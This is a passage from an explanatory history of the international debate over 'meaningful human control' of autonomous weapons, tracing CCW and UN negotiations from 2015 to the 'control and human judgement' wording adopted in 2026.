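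When the Socialist Party asked where meaningful human control ends, the Dutch government answered that it could give no exact boundary because every situation is different. Its defence of the "wider loop" works well for a short attack in a place the commander knows. For a weapon that searches for hours, it relies entirely on the commander's judgement and existing law. The concept identifies who must exercise judgement and when, but it sets no limits on what they may approve.

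Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme has a different weakness. Every exception to its firm limits would need international agreement, and a single state could block an exception in the CCW. They hoped that exceptions for weapons like Iron Dome would reduce governments' resistance to the general rule.

### How far states took up the proposals

Sharkey's levels showed how many kinds of human control "in the loop" can cover, but fellow members of ICRAC seem to have been their main users. Governments had reason to be cautious because many of them relied on supervised defensive weapons. A rule based on his 2018 judgments would have prohibited the automatic modes of these weapons, along with any system in which a person merely approves the computer's choice.

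Scharre and Horowitz's dimensions of autonomy were less threatening because they imposed no obligations. Researchers quickly adopted parts of their work. *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), from the Center for the Study of the Drone, reproduced their definitions, and *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also treats autonomy as having three dimensions. The Dutch advisers borrowed the loop categories and the emphasis on particular functions, which brought part of the scheme to a government.

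Only the wider loop became a state's declared policy. It let the Netherlands support meaningful human control without giving up weapons that nobody can recall after launch. The government told parliament in 2016 that it wanted a future GGE to discuss the term, and Reaching Critical Will lists a Dutch working paper among the documents for the group's first meeting in 2017. Welsh (2019) drafted two versions of part of a CCW protocol. One would require a human in the loop between the selection of a target and the attack, which he thought the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted. The other would accept a human in the wider loop, where people define the classes of target.

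In AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), the Dutch government asked the same two bodies to update their advice because the technology was advancing rapidly and the international talks had produced new insights. They replied in December 2021 with a report subtitled *The Importance of Regulation and Investment*.

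## The dispute over "meaningful human control" in the CCW, 2015–2019

Support for "meaningful human control" grew quickly after the first CCW meeting, but the parties did not include the phrase in any conclusion they agreed between 2015 and 2019. At the informal meetings of April 2015 and April 2016, delegations could praise or criticise it with little consequence. From 2017 the GGE had to adopt its reports by consensus, and a few governments then objected to "human control" itself as well as to "meaningful".

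### The meetings of April 2015 and April 2016

In the opening debate of April 2015, 32 countries spoke, and Wareham counted 18 that expressed interest in "meaningful human control". (Her footnote names 19, but one, Greece, is not on her list of speakers.) Most of these countries were European or Latin American, and the rest were Japan, South Africa and South Korea. They included none of the Security Council's five permanent members, although the United Kingdom had said in May 2014 that it was committed to such control.

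Not all the interested states supported the concept. Denmark said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, according to *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum for CCW delegates by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC). Switzerland, also among the 18, called the concept an ethical matter rather than a legal one and said that "meaningful", "effective", "adequate" and "appropriate" have no meaning by themselves. Poland, which first shortened the phrase to "MHC", found it a useful framework but did not want it to prejudge the outcome of the talks.

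France called meaningful human control "too vague" and thought predictability was a more promising subject. India said its doubts had deepened since 2014, and Pakistan said it was "equally confused". China warned delegates not to count silent states as supporters. Israel preferred to speak of human judgment, which it said people would apply when developing, programming, testing, approving and deciding to use a weapon. Russia did not adopt the phrase but for the first time affirmed the "unacceptability of losing control" of weapons.

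The campaign had given cautious governments a reason to hesitate over "meaningful human control". Wareham wrote that for the campaign the term "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban", because a duty to keep control and a prohibition on weapons without it would have the same result. Not every supporter of the term agreed. In April 2016 the Netherlands said it did not support deploying weapons that lack meaningful human control, but it refused to support a moratorium.

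At that meeting the United States again preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it was willing to discuss "meaningful human control". Pakistan said that the latter phrase offered an approach to the subject but no answer to the technological, legal and moral requirements. UNIDIR had written something similar in 2014. Switzerland proposed discussing tasks instead of control, and wanted to examine any weapon that wholly or partly replaces a human in carrying out tasks governed by IHL.

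The meeting had to agree on recommendations for the CCW's review conference that December, so its chair, Michael Biontino, needed wording that everyone could accept. The recommendations stressed the importance of views on "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. Wareham reports that Biontino presented this as a rapprochement between "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment." The compromise kept "appropriate" from the American phrase but replaced "control" and "judgment" with "involvement." That is a weaker requirement than either, since the engineer who wrote a weapon's software is also involved in what it does.

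The phrase gained more acceptance in bodies where no single government could block it. In November 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control". In February 2016 Heyns and another UN special rapporteur recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control". Two years earlier Heyns had used the phrase mainly in speeches.

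### Attempts to say what the phrase requires

Some delegates found "meaningful human control" vague in 2015, although Horowitz and Scharre had published a detailed account of it in a primer that March. The primer listed three components: conscious decisions by the people using the weapon, adequate information for those decisions, and proper weapon design and operator training. The Dutch advisers later endorsed all three.

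The components address three concerns. If a weapon malfunctions and strikes something its user never chose, perhaps nobody will be held responsible. People arguably ought to make some moral judgements themselves, such as weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, even if a machine could make them lawfully. And an army that fears falling behind its rivals may accept a weapon it cannot reliably control, which could attack many wrong targets before anyone stops it.

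Horowitz and Scharre based the requirements on how armed forces already use weapons. A pilot who bombs a planned target may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff and commanders chose it earlier. Each person is responsible for their own part, and none of them needs complete information about the attack. Air defences in automatic mode also meet the requirements, because people set their rules of engagement, switch them on and can turn them off.

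They left open whether control must rest with the general who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack, or the engineers who design the weapon. Article 36 had insisted on control over each individual attack. If control through design is enough, "meaningful human control" adds little to what the Pentagon already required, and the third component closely resembles the directive's rules on testing, training and clear controls. The United States could probably have accepted the primer's definition without changing its practice, so it must have objected to more than the practical burden.

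The British government also wanted a definition. In a letter of 6 January 2017, reproduced in full in Article 36's *UK government*, a Foreign Office official wrote that "an essential first step" for the new GGE would be to agree working definitions of lethal autonomous weapons systems and of "human control". Article 36, which had been asking Britain since 2013 to explain its promise of human control, welcomed this.

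The letter still gave no British definition of human control, but it defined autonomous weapons as systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction" and choose a course of action accordingly. No existing weapon can do this, and the government doubted that any would for many years. A definition of control that applied only to such weapons would not have affected existing ones such as the Harpy.

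The United States opposed even a working definition of the weapons. Its paper for the GGE's first meeting, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), argued that delegations drafting one would end up negotiating over what to ban. By the end of 2019 the GGE had agreed on neither of Britain's two definitions.

### The American objection

In April 2015 the American delegation repeated its objection that "meaningful human control" was too narrow, and added that the phrase could also be ambiguous. It gave its fullest explanation in an August 2018 paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, which argued that the central aim should be for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. By this test, it is a failure to shoot down a friendly aircraft, or to hit an authorised target when a ceasefire has been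 agreed since the authorisation.

The American paper distinguishes control over a weapon from judgment over the use of force. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex, exercising "little, if any, judgment". Article 36's example of a person who fires whenever a light comes on is nearly the same. Both sides therefore found this operator's role inadequate, but they disagreed about whether to call what was missing "control" or "judgment".

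They disagreed more substantively about "appropriate". The United States called it a flexible term because the right level of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. In some cases, it wrote, less human involvement is more appropriate. It gave the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as examples and expected such cases to multiply as the technology improves. The paper describes the directive as a deliberate choice to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. "Appropriate" therefore sets no minimum level of human judgment that every weapon must meet.

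The United States cited a system on its military aircraft to show that taking control away from a person can serve that person's wishes. If a crash into the ground is imminent, the computer takes over, pulls the aircraft away and returns control to the pilot. The example is sound, but it is an easy case because no pilot wants to hit the ground, whereas a commander may stop wanting to hit a target after the weapon is launched. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring a weapon to finish an attack within the time its users intended, or else to stop or request further instructions.

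The United States also made a legal argument. It wrote that the CCW and its protocols exist to protect civilians and ensure that people use weapons lawfully, and that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". It denied that autonomy creates an accountability gap, because people are responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose. It thought new international standards impractical, since advances in technology might soon make them obsolete, and wanted each state to review its own weapons, guided by the existing principles of the law of war. A government with this view would also have reason to resist a binding rule about "appropriate judgment".

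### The reply from Human Rights Watch

In their April 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch and IHRC responded to the earlier American statements. They thought "appropriate human judgment" seemed meant to express the same idea as "meaningful human control", but considered "control" more likely to ensure that people can reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. The two terms do differ, because good judgment at launch does not let anyone stop a weapon later. Article 36, however, did not think every weapon needed a means of intervention.

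The memorandum also cited the number of states that had referred to human control in their posted statements, at least 9 in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015. These figures measure attention better than agreement, because the 27 include France, India and Israel. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also wrote that the nine states calling for a ban were in effect calling for meaningful human control, but Pakistan, one of the nine, had objected to the phrase at both meetings.

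Their legal precedents are more persuasive. The Hague Convention of 1907 required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The legality of a Claymore mine under the treaty therefore depends on human control, because a soldier may fire it but a tripwire may not be used to set it off. The United States could still reply that states wanted to protect civilians and treated control as the means.

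The comparison with chemical and biological weapons is weaker because the worry about autonomous weapons is mainly that nobody chooses the target. People do choose where to release a gas, though they cannot control where the wind takes it.

The memorandum's argument about accountability drew on Nicaragua's case against the United States. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States, though involved with the contra rebels, was not responsible for their unlawful acts because it had not had "effective control" of the specific operations. Human Rights Watch and IHRC reasoned by analogy that control over each attack would make it possible to hold someone responsible for it, and that a commander without such control could escape liability.

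The two sides were partly talking about different decisions. The United States can hold a commander responsible for launching a weapon, but if the launch was reasonable and the weapon then destroys a clinic through an unforeseeable error, there may be nobody to punish. Human Rights Watch sees this as a gap in accountability, whereas a government could call it the kind of accident that also happens with older weapons.

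Campaigners continued to play down the difference in wording. In April 2018 Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told a side event that the terms states used, including control, judgment and intervention, all expressed the same need, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018). Four months later the United States, in its paper, called the focus on human control "misplaced".

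### What the Group of Governmental Experts adopted

At its first meeting, in November 2017, the GGE agreed that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict and that human–machine interaction needed further study. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* lists both conclusions. "Responsibility" and "human–machine interaction" became the terms the group could agree on.

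Many governments wanted binding rules. In April 2018 a group of African states called for a ban on weapons "that are not under human control", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). That August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Their proposal is probably the one the GGE's report describes as a mandate to "ensure human control over the critical functions". Neither of the quoted phrases includes the word "meaningful".

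The chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, dealt with the rival terms by listing them. His list, which appears in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), lets a reader assemble a phrase around the word "human":

| Part of the phrase | Options |
|---|---|
| Verb | maintaining, ensuring, exerting, preserving |
| Qualifier | substantive, meaningful, appropriate, sufficient, minimum level of, minimum indispensable extent of |
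| Noun after "human" | participation, involvement, responsibility, supervision, validation, control, judgment, decision |

The list allows 192 combinations, including "maintaining meaningful human control" and "ensuring appropriate human judgment". The chair described it as incomplete.

In his own summary, which did not need consensus, Gill wrote that delegations generally viewed human control as a core concept. The conclusions that the group adopted mention "human control" only when describing what some delegations had proposed. They instead include ten "possible guiding principles". One states that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another requires states to operate such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control", the usual military term for the hierarchy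 that gives orders.

The group also agreed to consider human–machine interaction at every stage, from political direction before development to assessment after use. This suited the United States, which had long argued that people shape a weapon's behaviour well before an attack. The group added that human responsibility "could extend to intervention" in a weapon's operation, but only as far as possible or feasible.

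In 2019 the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said the EU wanted another principle, on human–machine interaction. The GGE agreed on one in August. Acheson (2019) wrote in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons* that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom had objected to every reference to human control, in both the report and the new principle. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore the term but failed. The four objecting governments accepted the phrase "consideration of the human element".

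Acheson was campaigning for a ban, but the chair's account is compatible with hers. The United Nations *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records that many delegations considered meaningful human control necessary to comply with the law, while some, whom it does not name, questioned whether the concept was useful when people interpreted it so differently. The chair asked whether a future text should require direct human control with specific exceptions, or "meaningful (or another adjective) human control" with specific prohibitions.

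The British and French objections are surprising because both governments used the term at home. Britain's letter of 2017 promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the French armed forces minister had said in 2019 that France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that escaped "any form of human control". Acheson argues that the objecting governments were developing such weapons and wanted to prevent restrictions. They may also have distinguished between a national promise, which a government interprets for itself, and an agreed text, which other states can quote against it.

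Under the new principle, human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* (2019). Article 36 (2019) noted that this was the only paragraph added to the ten from 2018, and the ICRC (2019) welcomed it. The CCW parties endorsed all 11 principles by consensus that November, according to the Arms Control Association, but could not agree to start work on a legal instrument.

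The principles do not settle the main dispute. In the United States' view, people remain responsible whatever weapon they use, so a Harpy's crew already satisfies the principle on responsibility. Human Rights Watch could reply that nobody can be responsible for an attack they did not control, so the same principle implies a duty to keep control. The new principle requires only that human–machine interaction produce lawful results, and Britain and the United States already believed that existing law was sufficient.

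Delegations made some progress on the practical side of control. In 2019 several discussed limiting how long a weapon operates, how far it can range and which functions can run autonomously. UNIDIR's *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022) still counted the meaning of control among the group's most contentious topics. But it reported wide acceptance that people can limit an autonomous weapon through its settings, the environment in which they use it, and their interaction with it during use.

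### The loop terms in these years

The loop terms remained in use. Sierra Leone asked in April 2015 how to retain a human in the loop, and even the memorandum promoting "meaningful human control" warned of weapons that select and engage targets "without a human in the loop". But the terms rarely appeared in the formal talks. The American papers of 2017 and 2018 do not use them, even where the first reproduces the Pentagon's definitions.

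China and Russia do not seem to have kept the terms either. In Wareham's summaries of their remarks in April 2015, China discusses "meaningful human control" and Russia speaks of "the human factor", which it wanted to strengthen as autonomy increased. Both submitted papers to the GGE in April 2018. The chair's summary for that year lists nine characterisations of the weapons that delegations had suggested, without attributing them to particular states. None refers to a loop, though one describes machines that work "without any participation of an operator" and another mentions the absence of "human control after activation".

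The clearest reason for the change is in the same summary, where some delegations said that no single notion could describe people's role throughout a weapon's life, and gave "human in the loop" as an example of a "silver bullet" to avoid. The criticism is fair if the loop means the choice of each target, since that excludes testing, training and planning. The United States had another reason. In 2017 it advised the GGE not to set levels of autonomy, because competing schemes already existed and the technology kept changing. Governments that rejected "human control" also had no reason to prefer "human in the loop", which would have ruled out automatic fire by their own air defences.

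The main exception was the ICRC's call in August 2019 for human-on-the-loop supervision as a minimum. That same month, the GGE adopted a report that did not use the term "human control".

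## The wording of UN resolutions and the CCW draft text, 2023–2026

From 2023, the UN General Assembly in New York passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by majority vote, while the GGE in Geneva drafted, by consensus, a text that might become a treaty. The Geneva drafts used several phrases for the human's role, ending in September 2026 with "control and human judgement", which is neither "meaningful human control" nor a loop term.

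### The General Assembly resolutions

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on several matters, including "the role of humans in the use of force". This neutral wording let governments reply in terms of control, judgement or a place in the loop. In his 2024 report on the replies, António Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban only weapons that both function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and would regulate other autonomous weapons.

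A second resolution passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. A third passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. The resolutions do not bind states, but they can pass without the consensus that a CCW text requires.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

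In 2023 the CCW parties told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. According to Digital Watch's summary, an early version would have banned systems without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

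By 2025 the chair had written a background paper on the phrase, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. That September, Brazil spoke for 42 states that wanted to start negotiations from the rolling text. Their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) noted "growing convergence" around the phrase, though delegations there were still debating what it meant.

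The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" combined wording from both sides. "Control" came from supporters of "meaningful human control", and "judgement" was the American word. "Context-appropriate" replaced "meaningful" and reflected the American view that the right level of human involvement varies from case to case. Britain had promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in such weapons since 2022, so it may have supplied the adjective. Belgium later told the group that even "human judgement and control" was a compromise for the many delegations that had started from "meaningful human control".

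The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no longer used the phrase to define a banned class of weapon. It stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" for compliance with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through measures including:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- effects that users can anticipate and control, through limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
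- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon without human intervention
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself
- operation inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects

A crew launching a Harpy under these measures would have to limit the area and duration of its search, and the weapon could not significantly extend either by itself. The crew would not need a communications link to the weapon in flight if it destroyed itself when the time limit expired. Most of this resembles what Article 36 had asked for in 2013 and 2014. But the draft set no maximum area or duration, so a commander who allowed a very long search over a very large area could still claim to have set limits.

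At the March 2026 session, the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed replacing it with "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians. Pakistan's delegate later said that the proposal left out capacity, which is an ability to act, whereas care is a standard of conduct. If the rule requires only care, a commander who was diligent before the launch has satisfied it, whatever the weapon can do afterwards.

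In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft report that dropped the adjective. The clause now stated that "human judgement and control" were needed, and the draft made clear that this did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but regretted the loss of an earlier limit to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, and an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

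### The debate of 1 September 2026

The GGE's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On its second day the chair suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement", so that "human" no longer modified "control". The same day, in Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked states to attach "human" to both nouns.

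Speech-recognition software produced the transcript of the afternoon's debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), but the positions are clear enough to sort.

| Position on the new order | States |
|---|---|
| Supported it | Australia, Israel, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Preferred the old order but could accept the new one, in some cases on conditions | Bulgaria, Canada, Denmark, Greece, Norway, Panama |
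| Argued for the old order | China, Pakistan, Sri Lanka |

Israel objected to "human judgement and control" because the phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan its use and decide to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that the essential thing is for a human to make the judgements the law requires.

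Pakistan replied that people always take the control measures too, since people limit where and for how long the weapon operates and keep the ability to deactivate it. A text that mentions human judgement but only plain "control" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. The worry was reasonable. Later that afternoon, Finland's delegate said that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack after a person no longer could. Such a feature may well save lives, but it would be control by the weapon.

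The chair had partly met this objection in the next sentence of his proposal, which said that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly". That sentence also set a condition that mattered more than the order of the nouns. In either case, people had to determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use would comply with IHL.

Norway feared that under this wording a determination before activation would always be enough. A commander could make the determination, release a loitering weapon, and still meet the condition if the enemy parked a radar beside a clinic two hours later. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", and Norway wanted to add that changing circumstances may require them to reassess.

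Singapore thought Ireland's wording was unworkable because an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, so nobody could meaningfully intervene while it was firing. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway answered that the wording did not require constant control, but that whenever the law requires a judgement, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment.

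Norway's answer works for the loitering weapon, which the user could recall or restrict to a shorter search. It is less helpful for air defence, where the legal duty to take care still applies during the seconds in which nobody can act. People have to control an air defence system beforehand, by choosing where and when to switch it on. The ICRC similarly said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

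Delegations were just as divided over the list of measures. The ICRC said all of them were necessary, and pointed out that they set no thresholds and already reflected military practice. Israel and Canada regarded them as optional, depending on the context. The United States considered three always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. It wanted others, such as deactivating a weapon or cancelling an engagement, to apply only "to the extent feasible".

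### What the parties agreed in 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after the chair had stopped the clock for a last round of talks. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch presented the report the following week and described a requirement of "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The word order was therefore the one Israel and Britain had preferred. The second phrase follows an American suggestion and replaced a reference to international law in general and IHL in particular.

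The clause changed as follows.

| Version | Human-control wording |
|---|---|
| Early rolling text | Ban on systems without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" |
| December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed |
| July 2026 | "Human judgement and control" are needed |
| September 2026, adopted | A requirement of "control and human judgement" |

The adopted wording is a change from 2019, when the United States, Russia, France and Britain objected to every reference to human control in the GGE's report. But governments disagreed about what the wording meant. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye said hours before the adoption that "control and human judgement" set no new legal standard beyond existing IHL. Russia called human control an important element of compliance but said that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control.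 A government that takes this view can accept the phrase without changing how it uses any weapon.

Austria said a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for a treaty. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, were ready to negotiate from the group's text. These states had endorsed versions from before the final week's cuts.

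The Review Conference opened on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, the proposal had shrunk to a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

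The parties left the question of legal force to a later recommendation by the expert group, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The talks will therefore start from the wording "control and human judgement", but no rule that binds a state includes it yet.

### Which weapons the clause covers

The September 2026 report also defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group called this definition a working characterisation.

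The chair explained on 4 September that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Unlike the loop categories, this test does not depend on how people are operating the weapon at the time. A Patriot battery would seem to count as autonomous even when its crew must approve each launch, because it keeps the ability to fire automatically. The clause on control and judgement would then apply to the battery in every mode, which would be useful because the crew that shot down the Tornado was operating in the mode that required approval.

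The chair also addressed a question that Article 36 had put to the British government in 2015, whether a weapon may select among vehicles in a group that a commander has designated. He distinguished a specific group that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation, from a category of targets within which the weapon selects what to strike. A weapon still meets the definition if the attackers choose only the category. A Brimstone sent to find any tank in a designated area is autonomous, while one fired at a column that the crew has already found apparently is not. Scharre had made nearly the same distinction in 2014 to decide which weapons have a human in the loop.

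Targeting software is harder to classify. If a program recommends targets and a person approves each one, the person has intervened, and the arrangement seems to fall outside the definition. The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the boundary is less clear in a network, where one sensor may detect an object, an analytical program may identify it as a target, and any of several weapons may fire. Earlier drafts had covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The adopted wording requires only that they be "operating together", so on a literal reading it might cover a program merely because it can contribute to an autonomous attack. The chair thought the two wordings meant the same thing.

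Sari's reading could bring some targeting software under the clause, but only where the whole combination can attack without a person, so it would not cover a program that always waits for approval. A rule that requires a human in the loop would apply to an operator who approves 12 recommended targets in a minute, but would permit her to do so. Her approvals might well fail the requirement of control and human judgement, but that requirement does not apply because the weapon is not autonomous.

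### Where the loop terms survive

Twenty-seven states and two other delegations spoke on the afternoon of 1 September 2026. The transcript records none of them using "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, though they discussed the same matters in other words. Singapore gave the example of an air defence system whose operator is at best on the loop, and several governments feared the text would require "constant direct human control".

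National policies on autonomous weapons have also largely adopted other terms. The Pentagon's 2023 directive keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain uses "context-appropriate human involvement". Both set a standard without specifying a minimum level of judgment or involvement.

The phrase "in the loop" has lasted better in nuclear policy, where it states a rule. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two phrases mean almost the same thing here. A nuclear launch is a rare decision that a state reserves for very few people, so a government can promise to keep a human in the loop without giving up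 automatic mode on any air defence battery. The promise does not guarantee a good decision, because a president with a few minutes to respond to a false warning would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew of 2003.

In public argument, people often use "human in the loop" to express a demand. 虎嗅网's *美俄在联合国闭门删掉了AI武器的“人类刹车”，11月将迎关键一役* (2026), a Chinese blogger's commentary, accused the United States and Russia of deleting a clause under which people would review targets identified by AI before an attack. The blogger called such review the principle of the "human in the loop". This overstates what the earlier text required. The December 2025 draft required a human to assess the legal obligations, which a commander could do before launch, but did not require anyone to approve each target. It could hardly have done so, since it dealt with weapons that select and engage targets without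 human intervention.

The newer vocabulary appeared in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic would not let the armed forces use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Varella quotes its alleged wording, which forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The clause therefore applies only where another text already requires such control. The Pentagon's directive requires human judgment, which American diplomats had spent years distinguishing from control.
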